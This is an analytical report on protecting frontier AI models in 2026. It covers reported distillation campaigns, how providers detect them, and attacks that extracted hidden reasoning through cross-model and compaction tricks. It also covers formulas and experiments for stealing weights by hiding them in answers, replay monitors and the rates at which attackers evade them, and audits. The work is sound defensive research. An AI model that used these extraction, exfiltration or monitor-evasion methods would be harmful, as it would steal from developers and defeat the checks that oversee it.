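In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google's threat intelligence group reported a campaign of about 100,000 queries. Toner (2026) cites that report in testimony to the US Senate, along with letters and posts by OpenAI and Anthropic.

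Anthropic reported a larger campaign on September 10, attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). ThePrint reports that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of passing their customers' conversations to Claude and training on its replies. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies. Other laboratories bought transcripts from resellers of access to American models, who had saved their customers' conversations without telling them.

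On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory on this kind of copying that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. MeriTalk reports that the advisory puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. That total is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures, published two days later, which attribute 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Either the agencies counted only what they could confirm or they used "millions" loosely.

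Later that month OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign began on July 1, and on July 24 and 25 about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched its pattern. OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded. The company says it stopped the operation on July 28, by which time it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

The evidence for who ran these campaigns varies. Anthropic says it matched technical data about the accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders cannot check these claims without the data, but the claims are specific. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the campaign against it, but offered no technical evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Both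 companies compete with the firms they accuse, and the accusations support their case for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

There have been few public replies. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but published its story without one. China's foreign ministry called an earlier White House accusation, made in April, "slander", according to an Ars Technica report relayed by 4o4-ai. That reply rejects the accusation in general but doesn't address its details.

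### How providers find a campaign

A single distillation request can look ordinary. One example from Anthropic is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which many honest customers might also want. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that every common method of getting a model to show its reasoning also has harmless uses.

Providers look for patterns across requests and accounts. Anthropic watches for huge volumes of requests on a few narrow subjects, and for prompts that repeat the same structure with small variations. It links accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses and synchronised timing. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, spread their traffic evenly, as someone would to get the most use from many logins. Anthropic also exchanges technical clues with other developers and cloud companies, which may see other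 parts of the same campaign.

Linking accounts matters because limits on individual accounts stop only the campaigns that use each account heavily. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged more than 800 exchanges per account per day. The attackers who targeted OpenAI sent about four requests per user in two days, too few to exceed any reasonable usage limit.

Proxy services make requests harder to link by spreading them over many accounts and replacing any that get banned. Anthropic found one service with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When a laboratory passes on its own users' conversations or buys old transcripts, the prompts are no longer repetitive, because real people wrote them.

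Providers can count only the campaigns they notice, so a mock campaign would be a better test of detection. The developer would give a red team a budget, several hundred accounts and a model ability to copy, without warning the staff who look for distillation. The testers would record how many answers they collected before the bans, how many of their accounts survived, and how many honest customers the developer blocked in the same period. They would then train a student model on all the answers they had collected to see whether it gained the ability, because a fast campaign can finish before anyone reacts. At the peak rate of the Alibaba campaign, collecting the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would take 72 minutes.

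Anthropic has published a similar measurement for other forms of misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 judge each conversation just after replying. It flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1 percent of the rest. The comparison cannot reveal misuse that both systems overlook, but a mock campaign could, because the testers would know exactly which requests were theirs.

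### What false alarms cost

As with espionage campaigns, false alarms can outnumber real cases if distillation is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attempts to extract reasoning. Its classifier catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other requests, the upper limit Anthropic reports for its own classifiers. The classifier will then raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only one flag in twelve will be correct. At five minutes per flag, the provider would need more than 110 full-time staff to review them.

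Automatic blocking costs less, but customers bear the consequences of its mistakes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic may charge for a request it has wrongly blocked.

A provider can wait for several flags before it acts, but this protects honest customers less than it would if false alarms were independent. With independent false alarms, an honest account that sent 100 requests would have only a 0.015 percent chance of collecting three or more. In practice, a company that has a good reason to ask for detailed reasoning will keep asking for it, and the same classifier will probably flag it again. The customers most at risk are those whose work most resembles distillation, such as people who evaluate models for a living.

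### The flaw in OpenAI's compaction

OpenAI's API hides a model's reasoning by returning it in encrypted form. The customer cannot read it but can send it back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it left off. Because the model can read the reasoning, an attacker can try to get the model to repeat it. The operators of the July campaign moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and asked the model there to write it out, which did not require breaking the encryption.

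Becker recounts that in August, Panfilov and colleagues published a similar attack that worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack passed one model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which was easier to manipulate. The people behind the July campaign were therefore using this kind of attack several weeks before researchers described it publicly. The providers changed their systems, and by the end of August the published attack no longer worked.

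Becker's company, Xint, which searches for software flaws, found a way around OpenAI's repair that same month and disclosed it on October 26. The attack used compaction, a process OpenAI offers to reduce the cost of long conversations, in which a model condenses the conversation into a shorter encrypted item. OpenAI had stopped other models from reading a model's reasoning directly, but compaction ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning. Xint got that model to copy the reasoning into the condensed item, which two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, could then open and print. The attack recovered reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol at every effort level Xint tried.

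OpenAI confirmed the flaw, paid Xint $6,000 and deployed a fix on October 23, without saying what it had changed. Becker writes that the flaw allowed large-scale distillation. However, his demonstration used small, randomly generated puzzles, and a distiller would have had to run the attack many thousands of times without losing its accounts. It is more worrying that OpenAI had just repaired this weakness and missed a second path to the same data. Any feature that lets a model read hidden reasoning and write something the customer can pass on is a possible leak, so testers need to check every such feature whenever the API changes.

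### Does hiding the reasoning work?

OpenAI has tested how much a distiller gains from seeing a model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes the experiment, and 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives the numbers. The teacher, a model of GPT-6 Astra's class, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the full reasoning. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens.

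| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full reasoning clearly helped when the students had a large token budget. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, however, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench, while the student trained on full reasoning scored 13.6 percent. The latter may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens, but the scores alone don't show whether this happened.

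OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning limits the transfer of ability, but a competitor with enough computing power could make up much of the difference through reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, a light round of it raised the summary student from 1.5 to 30.6 percent, a much larger gain than full reasoning gave at either stage. *Compress-Distill* also suggests that the protection is limited, since students trained on reasoning condensed to between 9 and 21 percent of its length kept much of their accuracy. However, those condensed versions were made for training, and a developer can write its summaries to be less useful.

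A distiller can also ask the teacher model for a substitute for its original reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting explanation is plausible but may differ from how the model actually reached the answer. It can still help train a student model.

Developers have made the real reasoning much harder to obtain. In OpenAI's tests, six AI attackers adapted their methods to the model's responses, using only information that an outside user would have. Their average success rate at extracting reasoning about earlier questions was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Both the model and its safeguards had changed, so the comparison does not show which caused the drop.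 If 0.2 percent of requests succeeded in a campaign as large as MiniMax's, the attacker would still collect 26,000 pieces of reasoning, unless the provider banned the accounts first.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports what it calls early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest from Anthropic's own platform by around 90 to 99 percent. The estimate can include only distillers the company recognises, so it would overstate the reduction if others have learned to avoid detection or moved to a cloud provider.

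These defences have drawbacks for customers. OpenAI's API now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if a developer edits an earlier message. The model may then have to reason again, which delays the developer and costs money. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a software developer's blog post, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. This is a serious drawback for companies that run agents unattended, since a summary of the reasoning may leave out the sentence that would have warned them.

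Altering the answers has less experimental support. Krishna's team tried a watermark, in which the service deliberately gives wrong answers to a few queries so that its owner can later recognise a copy that has learned them. It worked against naive attackers but failed against those who adapted. Even a successful watermark would identify a copy only after it had been made. Making answers worse for suspected distillers might spoil their training data, but it would also give bad answers, without warning, to every customer the detector had wrongly flagged.

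### How much of the student came from the teacher?

The joint advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, claims that the Chinese laboratories' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". Anthropic says more cautiously that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. If the advisory is right, cutting off access to those models should slow the laboratories sharply.

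The number of exchanges is weak evidence either way. The 150,000 that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are about half as many as the worked solutions *Compress-Distill* collected from a single teacher, so they could hardly account for a leading model, unless DeepSeek had far more exchanges that nobody detected. But MiniMax's 13 million, if well chosen, could teach a model a great deal about programming agents.

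A teacher is also not essential. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on anyone's reasoning. A company that does want a teacher doesn't have to use an American one. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which weakens the claim that other open models merely launder the abilities of Claude and GPT.

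OpenAI's experiment is the best controlled evidence, but both of its student models learned from Astra. It measures what full reasoning adds to summaries, but doesn't show how well either student would have done without a teacher. To measure that, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without the teacher's data, using the same amount of computing each time. The accused companies could easily do this but have little reason to publish the result.

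Better defences may provide a rough answer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If companies that relied on distillation fall behind, he will have been at least partly right. But new chip controls could also slow them, and a company can keep using what it has already learned. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that each generation of distilled models gives Chinese developers lasting gains.

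### Is it theft?

Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "theft". Some of what the developers describe is clearly theft, because the accounts were opened with stolen credit cards or used stolen API keys. It is harder to say whether a company commits theft when it pays for its queries and then trains on the answers in violation of the terms of service. The company has broken a contract, but the owner still has the model and nobody has copied its weights.

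Copyright offers developers little help, since American law protects only works with a human author. Developers also trained their own models on a great deal of text without its authors' consent, so it is awkward for them to argue that learning from someone's output is stealing. Trade secret law may suit them better. It allows reverse engineering but forbids obtaining a secret by deception, so developers have a stronger case over model reasoning that they take steps to hide than over answers they sell to anyone.

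On November 20 OpenAI tightened its rules. They now forbid customers from using its models or their outputs to build a competing model, including by grading answers or selecting data, and explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. These contract terms let OpenAI close accounts, but they are hard to enforce against a company in China that denies breaking them. Just Security argues that the US government already has the legal powers to respond. OpenAI supports new legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models.

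## Stealing the weight files over the network

A thief who copies a model's weight files gets the model itself rather than the approximation that distillation produces. Anthropic expects this theft to become more attractive as distillation defences and stricter customer checks block easier methods, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of Anthropic's report on the security blog ai.rud.is.

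An attacker who has taken control of an inference server, for instance through a flaw in its serving software, can read the weights there but still has to get them out of the data centre. A model with one trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 27 minutes, which may be less time than the security staff need to notice. If the attacker could get out only 1 gigabyte a day, it would take 2,000 days.

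### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are enormous, while the answers a language model sends to any one customer are short, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights without hindering most customers. A thief then has to exceed the limit and risk setting off an alarm, or copy the weights slowly and give staff more time to find the intrusion. Such a limit would hardly protect a small file like a list of passwords, which could be sent out in a single message.

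Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its systems can block unusually heavy traffic. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. To set any limit, it first had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect intrusions. In its full report on these protections, Anthropic called the limits experimental and described them as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

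In its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the limits make theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the goal it had set in 2025. The limits were still among the ten security controls the company listed in August. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of those caveats concerns the limits. None of these later accounts gives the permitted rate or the time a theft would take.

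The developer has to add up the outgoing traffic from all its servers, because an attacker who controls many of them can stay under a limit set on each one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 2-terabyte model, that is only 200 megabytes per server.

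### How long a hidden theft would take

Instead of exceeding the limit, an attacker can hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers and collect them through customer accounts. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long this would take. They assume that the attacker can't walk out with a storage device, that the developer blocks anything that does not look like a normal answer, and that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one. The time in days is

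*T* = *M* · *c* / (*E* · *N* · *s*).

- *M* is the size of the weights in bits.
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 16-fold compression means *c* = 1/16.
- *E* is the number of bits that the service sends each user per day.
- *N* is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day.
- *s* is the hidden share, the fraction of the outgoing bits that can carry stolen data.

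If the developer has a probability *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

For the trillion-parameter model, *M* is 16 trillion bits. Suppose the service sends each user 8 million bits (1 megabyte) a day, and the attacker has 10,000 accounts and a hidden share of 0.1. The accounts together receive 80 billion bits a day, of which 8 billion are stolen data. The theft takes 2,000 days without compression (*c* is 1) and 125 days with 16-fold compression. If *p* is 0.1 percent, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from about 14 percent to 88 percent.

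The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody outside the company knows. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1 percent because they assumed attackers would adjust their activity to remain inconspicuous. If the developer had a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, the 125-day theft would succeed only 28 percent of the time, and at 5 percent a day it would succeed about once in 600 attempts. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, so an attacker who doubles the number of accounts halves the time without raising the daily risk, but more accounts and traffic would probably attract more attention.

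A developer could estimate *p* by giving a red team control of an inference server and having it try to send out a file of random numbers as large as the weights, without warning the staff who watch the network. The time the staff took to catch the team, over several attempts, would give a rough daily detection rate for attackers of similar skill.

Brown and colleagues use the example of a model like GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion parameters. They allow the attacker up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of 0.1. With their estimates, the formula gives very different times for different kinds of service.

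| What an average user receives each day | Bits per user | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 12 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

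A developer that offers video cannot limit its total outgoing traffic to what a text service needs, but it can keep the language model's weights on servers that send out only text and generate the pictures and sound on other servers. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the two sets of servers, so that those holding the weights never need a fast connection to the outside.

Even a text service would send out 3 terabytes a day if 100 million users each read ten pages, which is more than the size of the entire trillion-parameter model. A limit on total traffic would not stop an attacker who could fill all of it with stolen data. The developer also has to restrict how many accounts one attacker can hold and how much data the attacker can hide in each answer.

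### Compressing the stolen weights

Engineers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, and models lose little quality at up to about 4-fold compression. Engineers need the model to run fast while compressed, but a thief doesn't, because the thief only has to move the file once and can spend time and money restoring it afterwards. Brown and colleagues therefore compressed models much further than usual and then trained them briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

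The tests used two open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25 percent. AQLM is a leading method of compressing models for everyday use.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size reduction | Score after compression and retraining | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
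| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points, whereas AQLM, another compression method, reduced it to guessing. The retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data. The ability that survived must have come from the compressed file, because the same retraining applied to random weights produced a model that could only guess.

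Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression without reduced performance, which somewhat overstates the result. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a 14-fold reduction, so the theft in the worked case would take 144 days instead of 125. The compressed model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with a perplexity about 50 percent higher than the original's, and a multiple-choice test can miss this kind of damage.

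The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. It lost 5 points at 5-fold compression and 22 points at 11-fold, and at the two milder settings the method was hardly better than AQLM or no better. However, Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so the results don't show whether it was harder to compress or just needed more retraining.

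The team suspects that large models are easier to compress. It compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, and the compressed weights remained numerically close to the originals. But the team never tested the compressed model's performance, and a small average error in the weights does not guarantee that the model works.

These experiments are weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger than the two models tested and are valuable mainly for long programming and research tasks that MMLU does not measure. Much of the skill at these tasks comes from reinforcement learning, and the experiments did not test whether a short period of training on public text would restore it. The formula also leaves out the computing time needed to compress the weights on the server the attacker has broken into, which the developer might notice.

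Many developers have already compressed the models they serve. If the file on the server uses 4 bits per parameter, the theft in the worked case takes 500 days without further compression. Compressing the file to 1 bit shortens this to 125 days, a factor of four rather than 16. A cautious defender can sensibly plan around the 125-day figure, but nobody has demonstrated a theft of that kind on a frontier model.

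Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress by training a model so that its weights resembled one another less. This increased the size of the compressed file by 3 to 10 percent, which would add at most 13 days to the 125 days.

### Replaying requests on a trusted server

Simple filters can look for answers that contain long strings of numbers or very improbable wording, but an attacker can get past them by keeping the text natural. A better check relies on a model's answers being largely reproducible. A model usually picks each token partly at random, using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Another computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. An attacker who hides data in the answers has to change some of those picks.

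Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed a system that looks for the changes:

1. A gateway between the inference server and the customers records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server draws a random sample of the records and repeats the calculation.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ more than they should.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it. The inference server has to produce tokens one at a time, but the trusted server already has the whole answer and can check every position in a single pass, typically with three to ten times the throughput. It also needs to check only a small fraction of the answers. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day in answers of 2 kilobytes each sends 500 million answers. If 1 percent of them carried stolen data, checking a random 0.02 percent of all answers would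 catch about 1,000 of those in a day.

### Harmless differences

The two servers do not always agree, even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. A calculator that keeps three digits gives 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, because it rounds back down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An inference server's order of addition can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ too. The trusted server prevents one difference from carrying over to later tokens by checking each token against the answer the customer received.

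In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, the prompt and seed determined about 98 percent of tokens. An attacker could try to pass off changes as part of the remaining 2 percent. The system therefore estimates how likely rounding alone was to produce each token, and classifies the token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. The team calculated the most information that any attacker could send without choosing tokens the check would reject, rather than testing one particular attack.

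The experiments used 500 prompts from real chats and four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the answers' capacity to send out weights, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. In the paper's example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The factor of 200 applies to an attacker who could otherwise replace the answers with anything. The attacker in Brown and colleagues' model already has to write normal-looking text and can use only a tenth of it. If replaying cut that share from 0.1 to 0.005, the worked case would take 2,500 days instead of 125, or 20 times as long. This assumes that the two papers' measures of capacity are the same, which is only roughly true. At *p* = 0.1 percent, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 88 to 8 percent.

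Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower, in another. The difference matters a lot for a service that generates billions of tokens a day.

The design also assumes that the attacker controls the inference server but not the trusted server or the records, and can't predict which answers the trusted server will check. An intruder skilled enough to take over the inference server might well reach the trusted server too. But the trusted server is easier to protect because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. A developer could keep it almost entirely disconnected or run it on a copy of the code from before the intrusion. The method does nothing against a thief who sends data by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

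### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often harmless differences occur when a model's answers are replayed. On four open-weight models, between 0.4 and 1.75 percent of tokens differed, so 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one difference. An alarm that went off at the first difference would therefore be useless.

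They also tried the 2025 classifier as an instant alarm that goes off at the first token it classifies as dangerous. It went off in 98 to 100 percent of runs of 250 harmless answers. Each run contained more than 50,000 tokens, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce about five false alarms. The alarm never went off for one of the two attacks they simulated, because the altered tokens were all plausible enough to be classified as merely suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues had left developers to decide how to combine the classifications, though, and had not recommended an instant alarm.

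Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own method adds up evidence over many answers. It works like a gambler who bets that the server has been tampered with. First the developer records traffic while the server is known to be clean, and measures how often a harmless answer contains a difference too large for rounding to explain easily. Call this rate *q*. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and after each answer multiplies it by

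1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if it does not, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. If *q* is 0.2 and *λ* is 2, a flagged answer multiplies the stake by 2.6 and an unflagged one by 0.6. On a clean server, a fifth of answers are flagged, and the average factor is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1. The gambler therefore gains nothing in the long run. But six flagged answers in a row would raise the stake to 309.

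The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 200. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 0.5 percent chance of multiplying the stake by 200, however long the game lasts. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent in case they have underestimated *q*, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent over the whole life of the monitor. The full method averages seven such bets, each for a different size of difference.

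They tested it against one attacker who could alter the answers but did not know the seed, and a second who knew the seed and could make the changes look like harmless differences. The last two columns give the highest rate they tested for the second attacker and the share of runs in which the alarm went off within 250 answers.

| Model | Harmless answers with a difference | Answers before alarm, attacker without seed (median) | Hidden bits per token, attacker with seed | Runs detected |
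|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The method caught the attacker without the seed in every run and never raised a false alarm. The runs were reshuffled samples from the same 250 answers per setting, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate runs would be. But an attacker who controls the whole inference server will probably know the seed, unless the developer picks the tokens on a separate machine. The results for an attacker who knows the seed are therefore more relevant to a compromised server.

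The two models in which the attack was well hidden use only some of their parts for each token. They also had three to four times as many harmless token differences as the other two, which gave the attacker more cover. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause. The method also depends on customers' prompts, the software and the hardware staying as they were when the developer measured *q*, so the developer would have to measure it again after every significant change.

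An attacker who escapes detection at these rates still can't steal a large model quickly. At about four characters per token, the 10,000 accounts in the worked case would receive 2.5 billion tokens a day. Stealing the compressed trillion-parameter model at 0.030 hidden bits per token would then take 36 years. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the length in the test. Replaying requests can therefore protect the weights fairly well without protecting the keys and passwords on the same server.

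### Changing and marking the weights

A slow theft gives the developer time to change the weights before the thief has copied them all. Brown and colleagues studied a defence, first proposed by Buck Shlegeris in 2023, in which the developer regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. The team found that a thief could largely undo the transformation mathematically. They recovered one layer of a small model with a few dozen steps of extra training, but had much more trouble with a whole model. The defence would therefore delay a thief but should not be the only protection.

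A watermark in the weights, like one in a model's answers, helps only after the theft. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights that encode a label, such as the data centre and time at which that copy was installed. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the developer can read the label, prove where they came from and look for the intrusion in the right place. Brown and colleagues put a 128-bit label into one layer of a model in a tenth of a second, and could still read all of it after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

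That test was mild. Repairing their compressed model took a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many as the test used, and heavy compression changes the weights far more than a watermark does. They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The developer needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, so a thief who keeps the files private, or lets others use the model only through an API, may never be identified this way. Brown and colleagues still consider watermarks the most attractive of the defences they tried, mainly because they require almost no resources.

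### Encrypted computing hardware

Limits, replaying and watermarks are all designed for an attacker who can read the weights. Confidential computing uses a sealed area of hardware that is meant to stop attackers from reading them, even if they control the operating system. The experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth among the most important ways to improve AI security.

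Confidential computing does not fully prevent theft over the network, because the serving software has to run inside the sealed area, where the weights are readable. An attacker who takes over that software through a flaw in its code can use it to hide pieces of the weights in its answers. Developers who use confidential computing therefore still need limits on outgoing data.

Confidential computing is also supposed to protect the weights from people with physical access to the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, argues that Claude runs in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic probably has no reliable way to check who has had physical access to the servers. This is an outsider's inference, based on where customers can buy Claude rather than on an inspection. But any developer that rents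 its computers has to trust the owner's staff or rely on hardware that protects the weights from them.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers showed that such hardware offers limited protection against physical attack. They published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The processors encrypt what they store in memory, but in a way that still lets someone who can watch or manipulate the traffic learn or change protected data. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50, and those for the other two cost less than $1,000. The first two attacks worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, say their protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

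WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered secret keys that a processor uses to prove that it is genuine and running the approved code. This could be worse than reading one machine's memory, because an attacker who can forge such a proof might get a key server to release the weights' decryption key to an unprotected computer. TEE.fail showed that forged proofs could also undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA's AI chips.

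An intruder with only a network connection can't use any of these attacks, so encrypted hardware is still worth having against the attacker assumed here. It protects much less against a dishonest technician or a state that can send someone into the building. A developer can reduce the danger from forged proofs by releasing keys only to specific machines it has registered, but it then needs trustworthy guards and cameras around those machines.

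## Auditing how well developers protect their weights

Customers and governments mostly have to rely on a developer's own account of how well it protects its weights. Anyone with an account can test a hosted model's refusals, but attacking the servers behind it without permission is illegal. The public evidence consists of outsiders' estimates, occasional leaks and break-ins, and what developers write about their own security.

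One such estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. The estimate rests on published documents and news reports rather than inspections. The commentary also lists several security lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview early through a misconfigured publishing system, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of its programming agent, Claude Code. These lapses are signs of carelessness, but they are weak evidence about the security of the weights, which a company may guard far better than its web pages. An audit could settle how well the weights are protected.

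### How an audit works

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. They want auditors to cover model theft, among other risks. Combined with RAND's security levels, their proposal suggests how an audit of weight security would run.

The auditor first sets the scope by listing every place that holds the weights in readable form, or the keys to decrypt them. Besides the inference servers, these might include the training computers, backups, copies saved partway through training, and cloud companies' machines. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging one component as if it were the whole organisation. Finding no flaws in the inference servers means little if a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine.

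An audit should also cover models that the company uses only internally. Some have no safeguards because staff use them to measure how dangerous a model can be, so a thief could misuse them without first having to remove any refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that developers keep a full inventory of such models and notes that some may never go through the evaluations that would trigger stronger protection.

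Next, the auditor and the company agree on which attacker the defences should withstand, for example RAND's OC3, a team of ten professionals with up to $1 million. They also need to agree on what access that attacker starts with, since some intruders, like the people who reached Mythos Preview, begin with a contractor's access.

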